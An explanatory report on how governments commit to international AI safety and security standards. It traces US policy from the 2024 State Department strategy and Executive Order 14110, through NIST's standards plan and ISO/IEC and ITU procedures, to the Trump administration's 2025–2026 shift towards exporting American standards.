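# Diplomatic commitments to international standards for AI safety and security

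## What does a government promise when it commits to international AI safety standards?

When governments make diplomatic commitments on AI standards, they promise to work towards common international standards for the safety and security of artificial intelligence (AI). They make these promises in foreign-policy strategies, summit declarations and bilateral agreements. Diplomats negotiate the wording, but engineers do most of the work needed to fulfil the promises. They develop technical standards with company staff and some civil servants, agreeing on how to describe, test or manage a product.

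The case for common standards is partly commercial. AI companies sell in countries with different AI laws. If governments base those laws on the same definitions and tests, companies can move between markets more easily, even where the laws still differ. This argument recurs throughout *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's agency for measurement and standards. Standards also matter for safety, because a developer can do little with an aim such as "AI should be robust" until somebody writes down how to check it.

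### Who issues what, and to whom

Seven kinds of document recur in this field.

| Document | Who issues it | Whom it addresses | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign-policy strategy | A government, often through its foreign ministry | Its own diplomats, with foreign readers in mind | Sets aims and tasks; creates no duty to other states |
| Executive order | The US president | Federal agencies | Directs their work until a later president revokes it |
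| Summit declaration | The governments that attend and agree | One another and the public | Records shared aims, normally without legal force |
| Memorandum of understanding | Two or more governments or agencies | One another | Arranges cooperation, normally without legal force |
| Treaty | States | The states that join it | Binds them under international law |
| Technical standard | A standards body, an organisation that develops such documents | Anyone who chooses to use it | Voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory |
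| Regulation | A legislature, or an agency with powers from one | Companies and others in its jurisdiction | Compulsory |

Whether a promise between governments legally binds them depends on what they intended, not on the document's title, so a memorandum can occasionally be a treaty.

Officials also write plans because they are instructed to. NIST wrote its 2024 plan because President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required the Commerce Department to produce one. The plan lists tasks for federal agencies and suggestions for companies and researchers, but no foreign government could hold the United States to any of it.

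### Two meanings of "standard"

In engineering, a standard is "a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. NIST takes this definition from a guide shared by the standards bodies ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission). One example is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers the management system an organisation uses to run its AI work.

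Diplomats use the word "standards" for such documents, but also for general norms of conduct, as in "high standards of human rights". Texts switch between the two senses without warning. K4DD's *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025), an explainer from a British research programme on development and diplomacy, uses "standards" at one point for the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and further down the same page for the technical documents of ISO and IEC. The OECD principles are five broad recommendations, one of which reads "Robustness, security and safety".

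What counts as keeping a promise depends on whether a government has committed to principles or to technical standards. The leaders of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, can adopt principles at a single meeting, but they cannot adopt a technical standard because they are not a recognised standards body. The World Trade Organization also reserves the term "international standard" for the work of bodies whose membership is open to all WTO members, which excludes anything a closed group of allies writes for itself.

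Standards in the technical sense also guarantee little about safety. By NIST's count, the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI had published 28 documents by June 2024, and only three were mainly about measurement. Most of the rest covered concepts, terminology and governance. A government that promised in 2024 to adopt the existing international AI standards would have committed mostly to using certain terms and management procedures, with very few tests that a model could fail.

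### Safety and security

AI safety means preventing serious harm from an AI system's own behaviour or its misuse. AI security, in the narrow sense, means protecting the system from attack or theft. NIST uses the term this way when it lists attacks that corrupt a model or its data, or that expose its training data. Governments also use "AI security" more loosely, for the risks that AI poses to national security. This looser sense overlaps with AI safety, since a model that helps someone build a biological weapon is both a misuse problem and a national security problem.

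Executive Order 14110 told agencies to promote "AI safety and security principles" abroad, using the two words together. Since then governments have moved away from the word "safety". In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, the AI Security Institute, and said it would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The work has probably changed less than the names. In July 2025, for example, the British institute announced a fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, which is a safety problem by any definition.

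The choice of word matters in practice because different standards committees handle different subjects. In mid-2024, the ISO/IEC subcommittee on cybersecurity was drafting guidance on security threats to AI systems, while the subcommittee on AI had just published a report on functional safety, the engineering discipline of making protective functions work when needed. Judging by their titles, neither document was about the danger that dominates summit texts, which is that a general-purpose model could give a malicious user dangerous help. An official who has promised "standards for safe and secure AI" still has to choose a committee, and may find that none has the right project.

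### Who does the work

The ministry that signs a promise is often not the one that carries it out. Foreign ministries negotiate the summit texts and bilateral statements, but standards policy usually belongs to economics or trade ministries because standards can reduce or create trade barriers. *AI standardization and foreign policy*, a report from the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, found that European foreign policy makers took part in AI talks at the UN and the OECD but were absent from the bodies that write AI standards. The report recommends sending diplomats into the working groups, though they would first need training in the technology. For ministries without enough staff, it recommends at least monitoring the drafting and helping civil society groups take part. It also warns diplomats against over-politicising technical bodies, a risk that would increase if more of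 them joined the working groups.

NIST's plan, for example, divided the work among several agencies. The State Department and the Commerce Department were to get shared principles on AI standards into diplomatic texts. The National Science Foundation and other science funders were to steer research towards the gaps, and NIST, the Department of Homeland Security and the Food and Drug Administration were to encourage their experts to join standards projects. AI institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, can supply some of the measurement science that testing standards depend on.

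Companies matter at least as much. NIST describes the federal government as one participant among many in a system led by the private sector, and contrasts this with the European Union and China, where governments have a larger say. NIST favours the American model and its description reflects that, but ISO's membership gives the contrast some basis. The US member, the American National Standards Institute, is a private non-profit organisation, while China's member is a government agency.

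### How ISO and IEC make a standard

ISO and IEC are non-governmental organisations whose members are national standards bodies, one per country. According to ISO, many of these bodies are part of the government or work under a government mandate, while others are private. The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, SC 42, was set up in 2017 and had 60 countries represented in 2025, by K4DD's count. Each country has one vote.

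Under the common ISO/IEC rulebook (ISO/IEC, 2026), the procedure starts with a proposal, typically from a national body. The committee's participating members, who have accepted a duty to vote and contribute, normally have twelve weeks to decide on it. Two-thirds of those voting must agree, and in a committee with 17 or more participating members, at least five must also nominate experts. A working group then writes a draft, national bodies comment on it, and the committee chair judges whether there is consensus, meaning general agreement without sustained opposition from an important part of the interests concerned. Consensus does not require unanimity, and a sustained objection does not amount to a veto.

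Every national body, whether or not it sits on the committee, then has twelve weeks to vote on the text. A text that passes without technical changes can go straight to publication, but one that needs them normally faces a second vote of six weeks. To pass either vote, a text needs at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes against, not counting abstentions. One country therefore cannot push a text through or block it alone. If 40 national bodies vote yes or no, eleven votes against are enough to stop a standard that the other 29 support.

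A foreign ministry has little direct control over these standards. The national standards body casts the vote, and it may be a private organisation with its own members to satisfy. Committee chairs and working group leaders must set aside their national positions. A negative vote counts only if it comes with technical comments, so a national body that opposes a draft for diplomatic reasons must also find a technical objection. The ministry can still exert influence indirectly, by pressing for money for experts, lobbying the national body, and asking friendly governments to lobby theirs.

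### How ITU makes a standard

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a UN agency whose members include states themselves. eTrade for all's *New global agreements on AI, metaverse and sustainability* puts the membership at 194 states and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations. ITU calls its standards Recommendations and approves them by one of two routes.

Under *Resolution 1* (2022), ITU must formally consult member states on any Recommendation with policy or regulatory implications, and they must allow the expert group concerned, called a study group, to proceed to approval. Other texts generally take a faster route. Once a study group considers a draft mature, states and member companies have four weeks to comment, and the text is approved if nobody raises more than a typing error. Contested drafts are revised and go to a further review or a study group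 meeting. At the meeting, under the rules in ITU's *Report of the second meeting of the Telecommunication Standardization Advisory Group* (2023), a text that still lacks unopposed agreement passes unless more than one member state present opposes it. However, a single state can take a text off the fast route by declaring that the text has policy or regulatory implications. ITU's *Resolution 40* (2024) counts safety of life among those implications, so states could claim a formal say over many AI safety texts.

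Diplomats have much more control over ITU's process, and the State Department leads the US delegation. But ITU's AI remit is narrow. *Resolution 101* (2024), which governs its AI standards work, covers AI in support of telecommunications and information technology. General standards for managing AI risk come mainly from ISO and IEC, where foreign ministries have no vote.

### Five questions for any commitment

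A reader can test a commitment by asking:

1. Who acts?
2. What is the verb?
3. What must the actor produce?
4. By when?
5. What follows if the actor does not do it?

Take an invented line from a foreign ministry's strategy: "We will support the development of international standards for safe AI."

The "we" in a commitment could mean the ministry, the whole government or a group of allies. NIST's plan, by contrast, lists suggested lead agencies in brackets after each government task, so readers know whom to ask.

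A promise to "support" international standards is weak, because a government can keep it with a speech or a single travel grant. "Promote" is hardly stronger, but "will establish" can be checked, because readers can later see whether the institute or fund exists. Strong verbs tend to appear when the issuer has authority over whoever must act. In Resolution 101, ITU's members "instruct" the organisation's own study groups and director, but only "invite" states to promote ITU's AI standards.

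In the invented promise, the ministry commits to "development", which does not require a finished product. The ministry could point to a draft standard, a workshop or, in the looser sense of "standards", a paragraph of principles in a communiqué as evidence that it had kept the promise.

The commitment gives no date. A sensible date would have to allow for the pace of standards bodies and the state of the science. ISO/IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, although one extension of up to a year is possible. In 2024, NIST judged that some methods, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), might need more study before anyone could standardise them. It also warned that a standard written ahead of the science may be useless or technically incoherent.

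The sentence sets no consequences for a government that fails to keep its commitment. A legislature might ask questions, but other governments would have no legal claim. Standards bodies are stricter with their own members. A national body that fails to vote on an ISO/IEC draft gets a reminder, and it drops to observer status if it doesn't give a satisfactory answer within four weeks.

A more specific version might read: "By December 2027 the trade ministry will pay for five experts to help our national standards body propose an ISO/IEC standard for testing AI models, and will report the result to parliament." This names an actor, a product and a date, and the report to parliament would at least make failure public. It still does not promise a standard, because two-thirds of the participating members voting would have to accept the proposal, and enough of them would have to send experts,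 before official drafting could begin.

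## What did the 2024 US strategy promise, and how did it depend on an executive order?

On 6 May 2024, Secretary of State Antony Blinken launched the State Department's *United States International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy* at a cybersecurity conference in San Francisco. The strategy covers undersea cables, satellites, cybercrime and online freedom as well as AI, and sets priorities for the following three to five years. Blinken's theme was "digital solidarity", the idea that countries with shared goals should help one another build and protect their technology. AI standards appear mainly in the section on aligning countries' rules on data and technology, where one passage covers shared principles for AI and the next covers the bodies that write technical standards.

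Much of the strategy's passage on principles describes work already done. Diplomats had discussed AI at the G7, the OECD, the Council of Europe and the UN. The United States had signed the Bletchley Declaration with 27 other countries, and had agreed with Britain that their AI institutes would work together on measuring risks. The department also planned to lead a task force of US agencies on detecting and labelling AI-generated content, and was working with NIST and other agencies on a guide to managing AI's human rights risks.

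In the strategy's passage on standards bodies, the State Department accused China of pushing "top-down approaches" to standards and using its economic influence to compel support for its proposals. In response, the department said it would build up its own capacity to work in standards bodies, help American companies and civil society take part, and defend an open process.

Little of this was new. The State Department took its principles from the first US National Standards Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technology, which the White House published in May 2023 and which covers AI among other fields. Five of the principles are that standards work should be transparent, open, impartial and consensus-based, effective and relevant, and coherent. NIST describes the sixth as a commitment to participation by low- and middle-income countries, while the State Department wrote "broad multistakeholder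 participation", which American and European companies alone could satisfy.

### Five promises, tested

The table applies the first four of the five questions about actor, verb, product, date and consequence to passages from the strategy.

| Subject | Who acts | Verb | Product | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 code of conduct for AI developers | The US government ("we") | "continue to work on broadening acceptance" | More countries and companies that accept the code; no number | No date |
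| "New standards for AI safety and security" | US agencies, under the executive order | "establishes a process to develop" | A process at home | No date in the strategy; the order sets several |
| AI in Global Development Playbook | The State Department and the US Agency for International Development (USAID), with Commerce | "are leading an effort to establish" | A named publication | No date in the strategy; 29 October 2024 under the order |
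| Conduct of standards bodies | The United States, with allies, companies and civil society | "will work with" others "to ensure" | Standards processes that follow the six principles | No date |
| US presence in standards bodies | The State Department, with Commerce | "is building" | "Enhanced capacity"; no staff numbers or budget | No date |

On the fifth question, the State Department attached no consequence to failure in any of these cases.

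The playbook is the easiest promise to check, because it either exists or does not. But its deadline comes from Executive Order 14110, not from the strategy. "Ensure" is the strongest verb in the table, but it applies to an outcome no single government can deliver, since national bodies control the votes in ISO and IEC. None of the five passages commits the United States to a particular safety standard, or even to proposing one.

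### What "new standards" meant

The strategy's phrase "new standards for AI safety and security" comes from American domestic policy, though a foreign official who read only the strategy might take it as an offer to write standards together. It is a heading in *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the White House fact sheet that accompanied the order, and the measures under it are for US agencies and companies. Developers of the most powerful models would have to tell the federal government when they were training one and share the results of their safety tests. Agencies that fund life-science research would require screening of orders for synthetic biological material. The Commerce Department would write guidance on labelling AI-generated content.

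The White House put international standards work under a separate heading about leadership abroad, where it wrote of accelerating "vital AI standards with international partners and in standards organizations". The strategy's sentence about "new standards" therefore describes what Biden had told his own agencies to do and makes no promise to other states.

The legal text of the order is also worded more weakly than the fact sheet. The fact sheet said NIST would "set the rigorous standards" for red-team testing. The White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) gave NIST 270 days to establish "guidelines and best practices, with the aim of promoting consensus industry standards". Guidelines from a government agency are not standards in the engineering sense, although a standards body may later build on them. The State Department's phrase, "a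 process to develop new standards", is closer to the order's wording than the fact sheet is.

Biden based the duty to report safety tests on an existing statute, the Defense Production Act. The duty was compulsory for the companies it covered, but it did not apply to other governments, and the strategy did not propose that they copy it.

### What section 11 required

Section 11 of the order contains most of the instructions for work abroad.

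| Task | Lead | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Expand talks with allies and explain US AI policy to them | State Department | None |
| Lead efforts towards an international framework for AI's risks and benefits | State Department | None |
| Write a plan for global engagement on AI standards | Commerce Department | 270 days (26 July 2024) |
| Report to the president on priority actions under that plan | Commerce Department | 180 days after the plan |
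| Publish the AI in Global Development Playbook | State Department and USAID | 365 days (29 October 2024) |
| Develop a Global AI Research Agenda | State Department and USAID | 365 days (29 October 2024) |
| Plan how to encourage the use abroad of AI safety and security guidelines for critical infrastructure | Department of Homeland Security | 270 days (26 July 2024) |
| Report to the president on reducing cross-border risks to US infrastructure | Department of Homeland Security | 180 days after that plan |

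Every task with a deadline in section 11 ends in a document that American officials can write without anyone else's agreement. The tasks that need foreign consent have no deadline, which is sensible because a president cannot set deadlines for other governments. Agencies could therefore meet every deadline without changing any international standard.

The instruction on technical standards is also several steps away from a finished standard. Commerce, working with the State Department, had to "lead preparations for a coordinated effort" with allies and standards bodies. The plan "may include" work on terminology, data practices, checking whether AI systems are trustworthy, and risk management, which left the choice of subjects open. Biden required Commerce to follow two existing texts, the 2023 national standards strategy and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations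 that build or use AI.

Biden issued the executive order on presidential authority, without a vote in Congress. Its final section makes the work subject to available funding and rules out any right that a party could enforce against the United States, so neither a foreign government nor an American citizen could have sued in an American court over a late playbook.

The State Department did not need the order to talk to other governments about AI, and parts of its strategy were based on other documents. These included the 2023 standards strategy and memoranda on sharing information about standards, which the United States had signed with its partners in the Quad (Australia, India and Japan) and in its Trade and Technology Council with the EU. The order added a division of labour, a set of deadlines and a duty to report to the president. These additions made the AI promises checkable, but they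 were also the easiest parts to remove. The strategy's plans extended to at least 2027, but Biden's term ended in January 2025, and Donald Trump revoked the order on the first day of his new term.

### How NIST wrote the standards plan

One of these tasks produced the plan for global engagement. Commerce assigned the work to NIST, which asked for public comments in December 2023. The notice, NIST's *AI Standards* (2023), set a deadline of 2 February 2024. More than 65 of the responses dealt with AI standards, and NIST also held listening sessions with companies, academics, civil society groups and foreign officials.

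NIST released a draft on 29 April 2024, a week before Blinken's speech. The Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal, published the call for comments on 7 May, with a deadline of 2 June. The State Department therefore launched its strategy while the document that would give the details of its standards policy was still a draft.

The draft drew 57 comments. Companies and trade associations dominate NIST's list of submitters, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Mastercard and Lockheed Martin. The list also includes the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the RAND Corporation, the campaign group Control AI, and Tennessee's attorney general together with 13 other states.

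Business groups wanted standards to stay voluntary. Business Roundtable, an association of more than 200 chief executives, urged NIST to further emphasize the American model of working with industry, and argued that standards bodies should not get ahead of the science. TechNet, a technology trade group, wanted global standards based on evidence, "not policy preferences".

In the earlier round, Omaar, Prabhakar and Cory's *Comments to NIST on Developing AI Standards and International Engagement* (2024) asked NIST to work with other agencies first on well-defined objectives for safety and trust in each agency's field, and then to use those objectives to guide the technical standards. For safety, this order seems better. A test can measure how often a model gives dangerous help, but somebody still has to decide how often is too often, and that decision is a policy preference however good the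 evidence is. NIST acknowledged part of the problem in its final plan by calling for more foundational work on how organisations should set their tolerance for risk.

NIST approved the final version on 25 July 2024 and posted it the next day, exactly on the deadline.

### What the plan recommends

NIST sorted possible topics for standards into three tiers based on how clear the need was, how much global involvement would help, how much speed mattered, and whether the science was mature enough.

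The top tier, "urgently needed and ready for standardization", includes terminology, methods of testing and measurement, ways to record where digital content came from, risk management, security and privacy, and incident response plans. The middle tier covers subjects that need more scientific work or depend on other standards. Conformity assessment (checking that a product or organisation meets a standard) is in this tier because the standard must exist first. The bottom tier covers subjects that need substantial basic research first, such as techniques for explaining how an AI system reached its output and ways of combining people and AI systems in decision-making.

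The top tier offers less for safety than its title suggests, because NIST placed a whole subject there if at least one part of it was ready. In testing, the readier parts were tests for bias and general methods, such as showing that a test measures what it is meant to measure. NIST thought further work might be needed to establish which testing approaches work best for safety risks, and how to measure whether a safeguard is effective. A diplomat who wanted an international standard for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, would have found testing in the urgent tier but no established method for testing those models' safety.

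NIST recommended doing more standards work, involving more kinds of people in it, and persuading other countries to rely on international standards. Its specific suggestions included translating important documents, using foreign aid to train standards experts in partner countries, and taking a standards "roadshow" to AI conferences, where many researchers know little about the standards system. It also wanted diplomats to bring up standards in bilateral talks on AI and in scientific collaborations.

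NIST preferred international standards to "crosswalks", documents that map one country's framework onto another's, because a shared standard is more durable and more widely acceptable. It admitted that standards are typically much slower to produce and expected crosswalks to remain useful in the meantime.

NIST attached no dates or sums of money to the government actions suggested in the strategy. It said an implementation plan would follow and describe what agencies would do over the next 180 days. The report to the president was due on 22 January 2025, two days after Trump revoked the executive order that required it. NIST kept the strategy and reissued it in April 2025 with minor editorial changes.

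### The reliance on private standards work

Like NIST, the State Department preferred standards work led by companies, and it described US policy as "private-sector led" and "industry-driven". Many of the recommendations in NIST's plan therefore depended on companies to carry them out.

This makes sense because companies are more likely to adopt a voluntary standard that their own engineers consider workable, and because they employ many of the people who understand the systems. Business Roundtable made both points in its comments.

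This arrangement still limits what US diplomats can deliver. If American companies decide that a safety standard is premature or too expensive, US officials can argue, fund research and send their own experts, but US policy leaves the lead to industry. The companies with the most relevant expertise are also the ones that a demanding standard would constrain. NIST's remedy was to widen participation by training smaller companies, academics and civil society groups, and by providing more resources for participants from poorer countries. That could help, but training does not cover participants' salaries during years of committee meetings, and the plan did not say how much money would be available.

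### How company pledges became foreign policy

In the order, the White House assigned tasks to diplomats, who had meanwhile been taking domestic arrangements abroad. In July 2023 Biden announced that seven leading companies had made voluntary commitments on safe, secure and transparent AI development. Eight more companies joined in September, including one based outside the United States.

According to the State Department, the United States then "internationalized and expanded on" the pledges through the G7's Hiroshima process, which Japan led. The process produced a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, released in October 2023. The department next aimed to persuade countries and companies outside the G7 to accept the code.

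In Section 11 of the order, Biden made this approach a standing duty by instructing the secretary of state to encourage allies to support voluntary commitments "similar to those that United States companies have made". The G7 released its code in the same month as the order, so the instruction cannot explain how the code came about. Biden was directing the State Department to continue work that was already producing results.

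The pledges were useful to diplomats because they already existed. Congress had passed no general AI safety law that the United States could offer as a model, but officials could show allies a text that 15 companies had accepted, even before anyone knew how well the companies would keep their word. However, the pledges had no legal force in the United States, so diplomats could not present them to allies as binding rules.

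The strategy reproduces the code's eleven points, one of which is that developers should advance international technical standards and, where appropriate, adopt them. Governments had turned the companies' promises to the White House into this international code, and under it, the companies would work through standards bodies in which they were already leading participants.

In its introduction to the strategy, the State Department wrote that the success of US efforts "depends in part on consistency and action at home", both in policy and in execution.

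### Praise and criticism at the time

In DFRLab's *International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy*, a commentary from the Atlantic Council think tank, Graham Brookie welcomed the explicit connection between how the United States governs technology at home and how it deals with other countries. He also praised the strategy's clarity, but called it "more a statement of purpose than actualized impact", since much would depend on how the State Department's new cyber bureau put it into practice. CyberScoop's *State Department wants 'digital solidarity' at center of tech diplomacy*, a news report from the day of the launch, was less positive. It described a long list of hard diplomatic problems and said the strategy mostly restated existing policy. The latter criticism is fair for AI standards, because the main commitments came from the 2023 standards strategy and the executive order.

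In *Digital Solidarity in U.S. Foreign Policy*, Fang and Hwang (2024) objected to dividing the world into democracies that make rights-respecting technology and autocracies that make harmful technology. They pointed out that democracies also misuse surveillance tools, and that Chinese rules on AI often resemble Western ones. They wanted Washington and Beijing to take the politics out of standard-setting and look for common ground, and they cited China's attendance at Britain's AI Safety Summit as a sign that this was possible.

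Fang and Hwang's argument is stronger against the strategy's general tone than against its passage on standards. China takes part and votes in the open, consensus-based process that the State Department defended, and Biden's order called for promoting AI safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors". But the strategy's standards passage mentions China only as a rival, and the strategy does not task diplomats with seeking agreement with Beijing on AI safety. Fang and Hwang did not explain how to depoliticise a committee if one government presses others for their votes, as the State Department accused China of doing.

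The think tank CSIS was more positive about the strategy's work on AI than about the rest of it. Its assessment, *A New Future for Digital Solidarity*, listed consensus on global norms for responsible AI as one of four signs by which to judge the strategy, and found early progress. The State Department had since published its guide to AI and human rights, and had joined eight American technology companies in committing $100 million to the use of AI for sustainable development. The assessment also criticised the strategy for offering no concrete steps to adapt US diplomacy to different partners' needs, and no clear plan for dealing with states that ignored its principles.

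Section 11 of the executive order and the plan NIST was writing did contain some of the missing steps on AI standards. CSIS, writing before the November 2024 election, left it to the next administration to decide how to pursue the strategy's aims.

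## What happened to the US promises after the order was revoked?

Trump revoked Biden's AI order, Executive Order 14110, on 20 January 2025, along with 77 other executive actions, in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). He justified the revocations with complaints about diversity programmes, border policy and climate regulation, and gave no reason specific to AI.

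The order's instructions ended immediately, so AI developers no longer had to report their safety tests to the government, and the Commerce Department no longer had to report to the president on its standards plan. Documents that agencies had already published stayed in place unless someone withdrew them. Trump told his domestic and economic policy directors to review what agencies had done under the revoked orders. The State Department's 2024 strategy was a separate document, so revoking the order did not cancel it, but its sentence about new standards for AI safety and security now referred to a process that no presidential order required.

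Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which dealt only with AI. The order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), set the aim of sustaining and enhancing "America's global AI dominance". It required three presidential advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to produce an action plan within 180 days. Agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new aim. The order does not mention standards or give diplomats any instructions, so decisions about what to promise abroad had to wait for the plan.

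### What survived

NIST's plan for global engagement on AI standards survived. The April 2025 edition still listed the State Department and USAID as contributors, although the Trump administration was by then dismantling USAID. The plan favored voluntary standards led by companies, which suited both administrations and probably helped it through the review. But once Biden's order was revoked, agencies lost their main reason to act on the plan.

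The AI Safety Institute also kept much of its work when it became CAISI in June 2025. The U.S. government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published the following month, gave the centre many tasks, which included evaluating frontier models for risks such as cyber-attacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, looking for backdoors in foreign AI systems, and checking Chinese models for censorship. The institute had signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), reports that CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

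The United States therefore still has a body that can do the measurement science that safety standards depend on. Its connection to diplomacy is less clear. The action plan's pillar on diplomacy and security lists AI developers, US agencies and research institutions as partners for CAISI's evaluations, but not other countries' AI institutes.

The State Department changed more. Its 2025 reorganisation made the cyber bureau, which was responsible for carrying out the 2024 strategy, report to the under secretary for economic affairs. By 2026 the department's economic officials were leading much of its AI diplomacy. The under secretary, Jacob Helberg, spoke publicly on AI policy, and the Bureau of Economic and Business Affairs offered grants for the department's new technology partnership, Pax Silica.

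### From fair process to American standards

The U.S. government set out in the action plan's third pillar to "drive adoption of American AI systems, computing hardware, and standards throughout the world". It complained that too many efforts in bodies such as the UN, the OECD, the G7 and the ITU had promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or had come under the influence of Chinese companies. It recommended that the State and Commerce departments use the American position in diplomatic and standards bodies to "vigorously advocate" an approach that promotes innovation and reflects American values.

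Trump ordered part of this on 23 July 2025, the day the plan came out. Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (White House, 2025), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up an export programme. Groups of companies would propose packages of American chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications for particular countries, and the government would provide loans, guarantees and other finance for the packages it selected.

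| Subject | State Department strategy, May 2024 | Action plan and Executive Order 14320, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim for standards | Standards processes that follow six principles, including openness and consensus | "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide" |
| Codes of conduct | "continue to work on broadening acceptance" of the G7 code | Criticism of "vague 'codes of conduct'" |
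| Rivals | Objection to China's "top-down approaches" to standards | "counter authoritarian influence" |
| Partners | Allies, companies and civil society | "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance" |
| State Department's task | Build capacity to work in standards bodies | "promote the export of American AI technologies and standards" |

The Biden and Trump administrations both wanted American companies to lead standards work and treated China as a rival, but they defined success differently. Under the 2024 wording, the United States could lose a vote in ISO and still count the result as a success if the process was open and fair, whereas under the 2025 wording, even a fair process would be a failure if it produced somebody else's standard.

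The new aim may also be harder to achieve in ISO and IEC, where national bodies vote on standards. Those bodies have little reason to support a text just because the US government calls it an American export. US experts would still have to persuade them on technical grounds.

Although the administration was hostile to codes of conduct, it evidently still accepted some common safety rules. In the plan, it kept Biden's idea of screening orders for synthetic biological material but made the measure stricter, calling for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". It also promised to work with allies on adoption abroad, which it called essential.

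### What is an American standard?

The phrase "American standards" is hard to define because the federal government leaves most technical standards to private bodies. One candidate for export is NIST's voluntary guidance, especially its AI Risk Management Framework. But the action plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from that framework, so a foreign government that had already based its guidance on it could find that the two no longer match.

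Another possibility is that buyers will have to accept American conditions. According to the plan, export deals should meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards". A country that wanted the chips would have to comply, but these requirements would be set by contract rather than by consensus among standards bodies.

The word "standard" also has a third sense in the plan. The U.S. government wrote that open models, which anyone can download and modify, "could become global standards in some areas of business". A product becomes a standard in this sense when enough people use it, without any committee's approval. Wide use is not evidence that a model is safe.

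The White House mentioned standards in the export order's statement of purpose and in the secretary of state's task, but left them out of the list of what a package must include. Companies could therefore meet the requirements without naming a single standard. The White House also set no deadline for the secretary's strategy for exporting technologies and standards, whereas Biden had set dates for the standards plan and the development playbook.

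The National Security Strategy of late 2025 repeated the aim without defining it. The American National Standards Institute's *U.S. National Security Strategy Released* (2025) highlights the relevant sentence, which says the administration wants "U.S. technology and U.S. standards", particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, to "drive the world forward". By the five questions used earlier, this statement is weaker than anything in the 2024 strategy because it names neither an agency nor a product.

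### What US officials told other governments in 2026

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, presented the new policy at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. In the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he rejected global governance of AI and warned against "bureaucracies and centralized control". He offered countries "real AI sovereignty", meaning they would use the best available technology, much of it American, while keeping sensitive data at home.

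The same announcement included the AI Agent Standards Initiative, the closest thing to a standards project in the new policy. NIST would "facilitate the development" of secure standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, and try to ensure that agents from different makers work together. As in 2024, industry would write much of the standards with the government's help.

A few weeks earlier, an official in the Office of the National Cyber Director had promised that the US would use diplomacy to promote American standards for AI cybersecurity. CyberScoop's *US wants to push its view of AI cybersecurity standards* (2026) noted that the action plan does not explicitly mention promoting cybersecurity standards abroad, though the government had released two guides for international readers in 2025. Security was becoming the part of this subject where the administration was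 most willing to work with others.

Helberg's remarks on 1 June 2026 fit this pattern. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* reported that he called the White House "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance" but saw potential benefits in coordinating on cyber threats, deepfakes and risks to physical infrastructure. He added that the administration had not yet decided how to proceed, which accurately described an unsettled policy but gave allies little to rely on.

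By August the administration was again promising to take part in standards bodies. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) promises to work with like-minded partners on norms and standards for critical technologies, and to ensure "robust and deliberate American participation on international standards bodies". The second promise is consistent with Biden administration policy, but the first requires that the standards "enable rather than hinder U.S. competitiveness", a condition the 2024 strategy lacked.

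This does not necessarily contradict Kratsios, since a government can take part in ISO and IEC while opposing a world regulator for AI. But if a demanding safety standard slowed American companies down, US delegates would have a written instruction to resist it, however good the technical case.

In the strategy, the White House also wrote that mutual restraint can sometimes serve American interests, and cited the bans on biological and chemical weapons. It did not propose restraint for AI, although it listed the approach of artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) as a possible source of new threats.

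### Pax Silica

The largest diplomatic product of the new policy is Pax Silica, a State Department initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals. It began in December 2025 with the non-binding *Pax Silica Declaration*, whose opening is mostly about economic security and growth. The opening comes closest to a safety commitment where the signatories recognise that "trustworthy systems are essential to safeguarding our mutual security and prosperity".

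At a second summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, ten more partners joined, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, bringing the total to 24 by Tanner and colleagues' count. The United States and 34 others also signed a separate text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, in which they "express our desire to pursue an approach to AI that promotes entrepreneurship and innovation". This wording does not require any specific action. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarised the text as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation.

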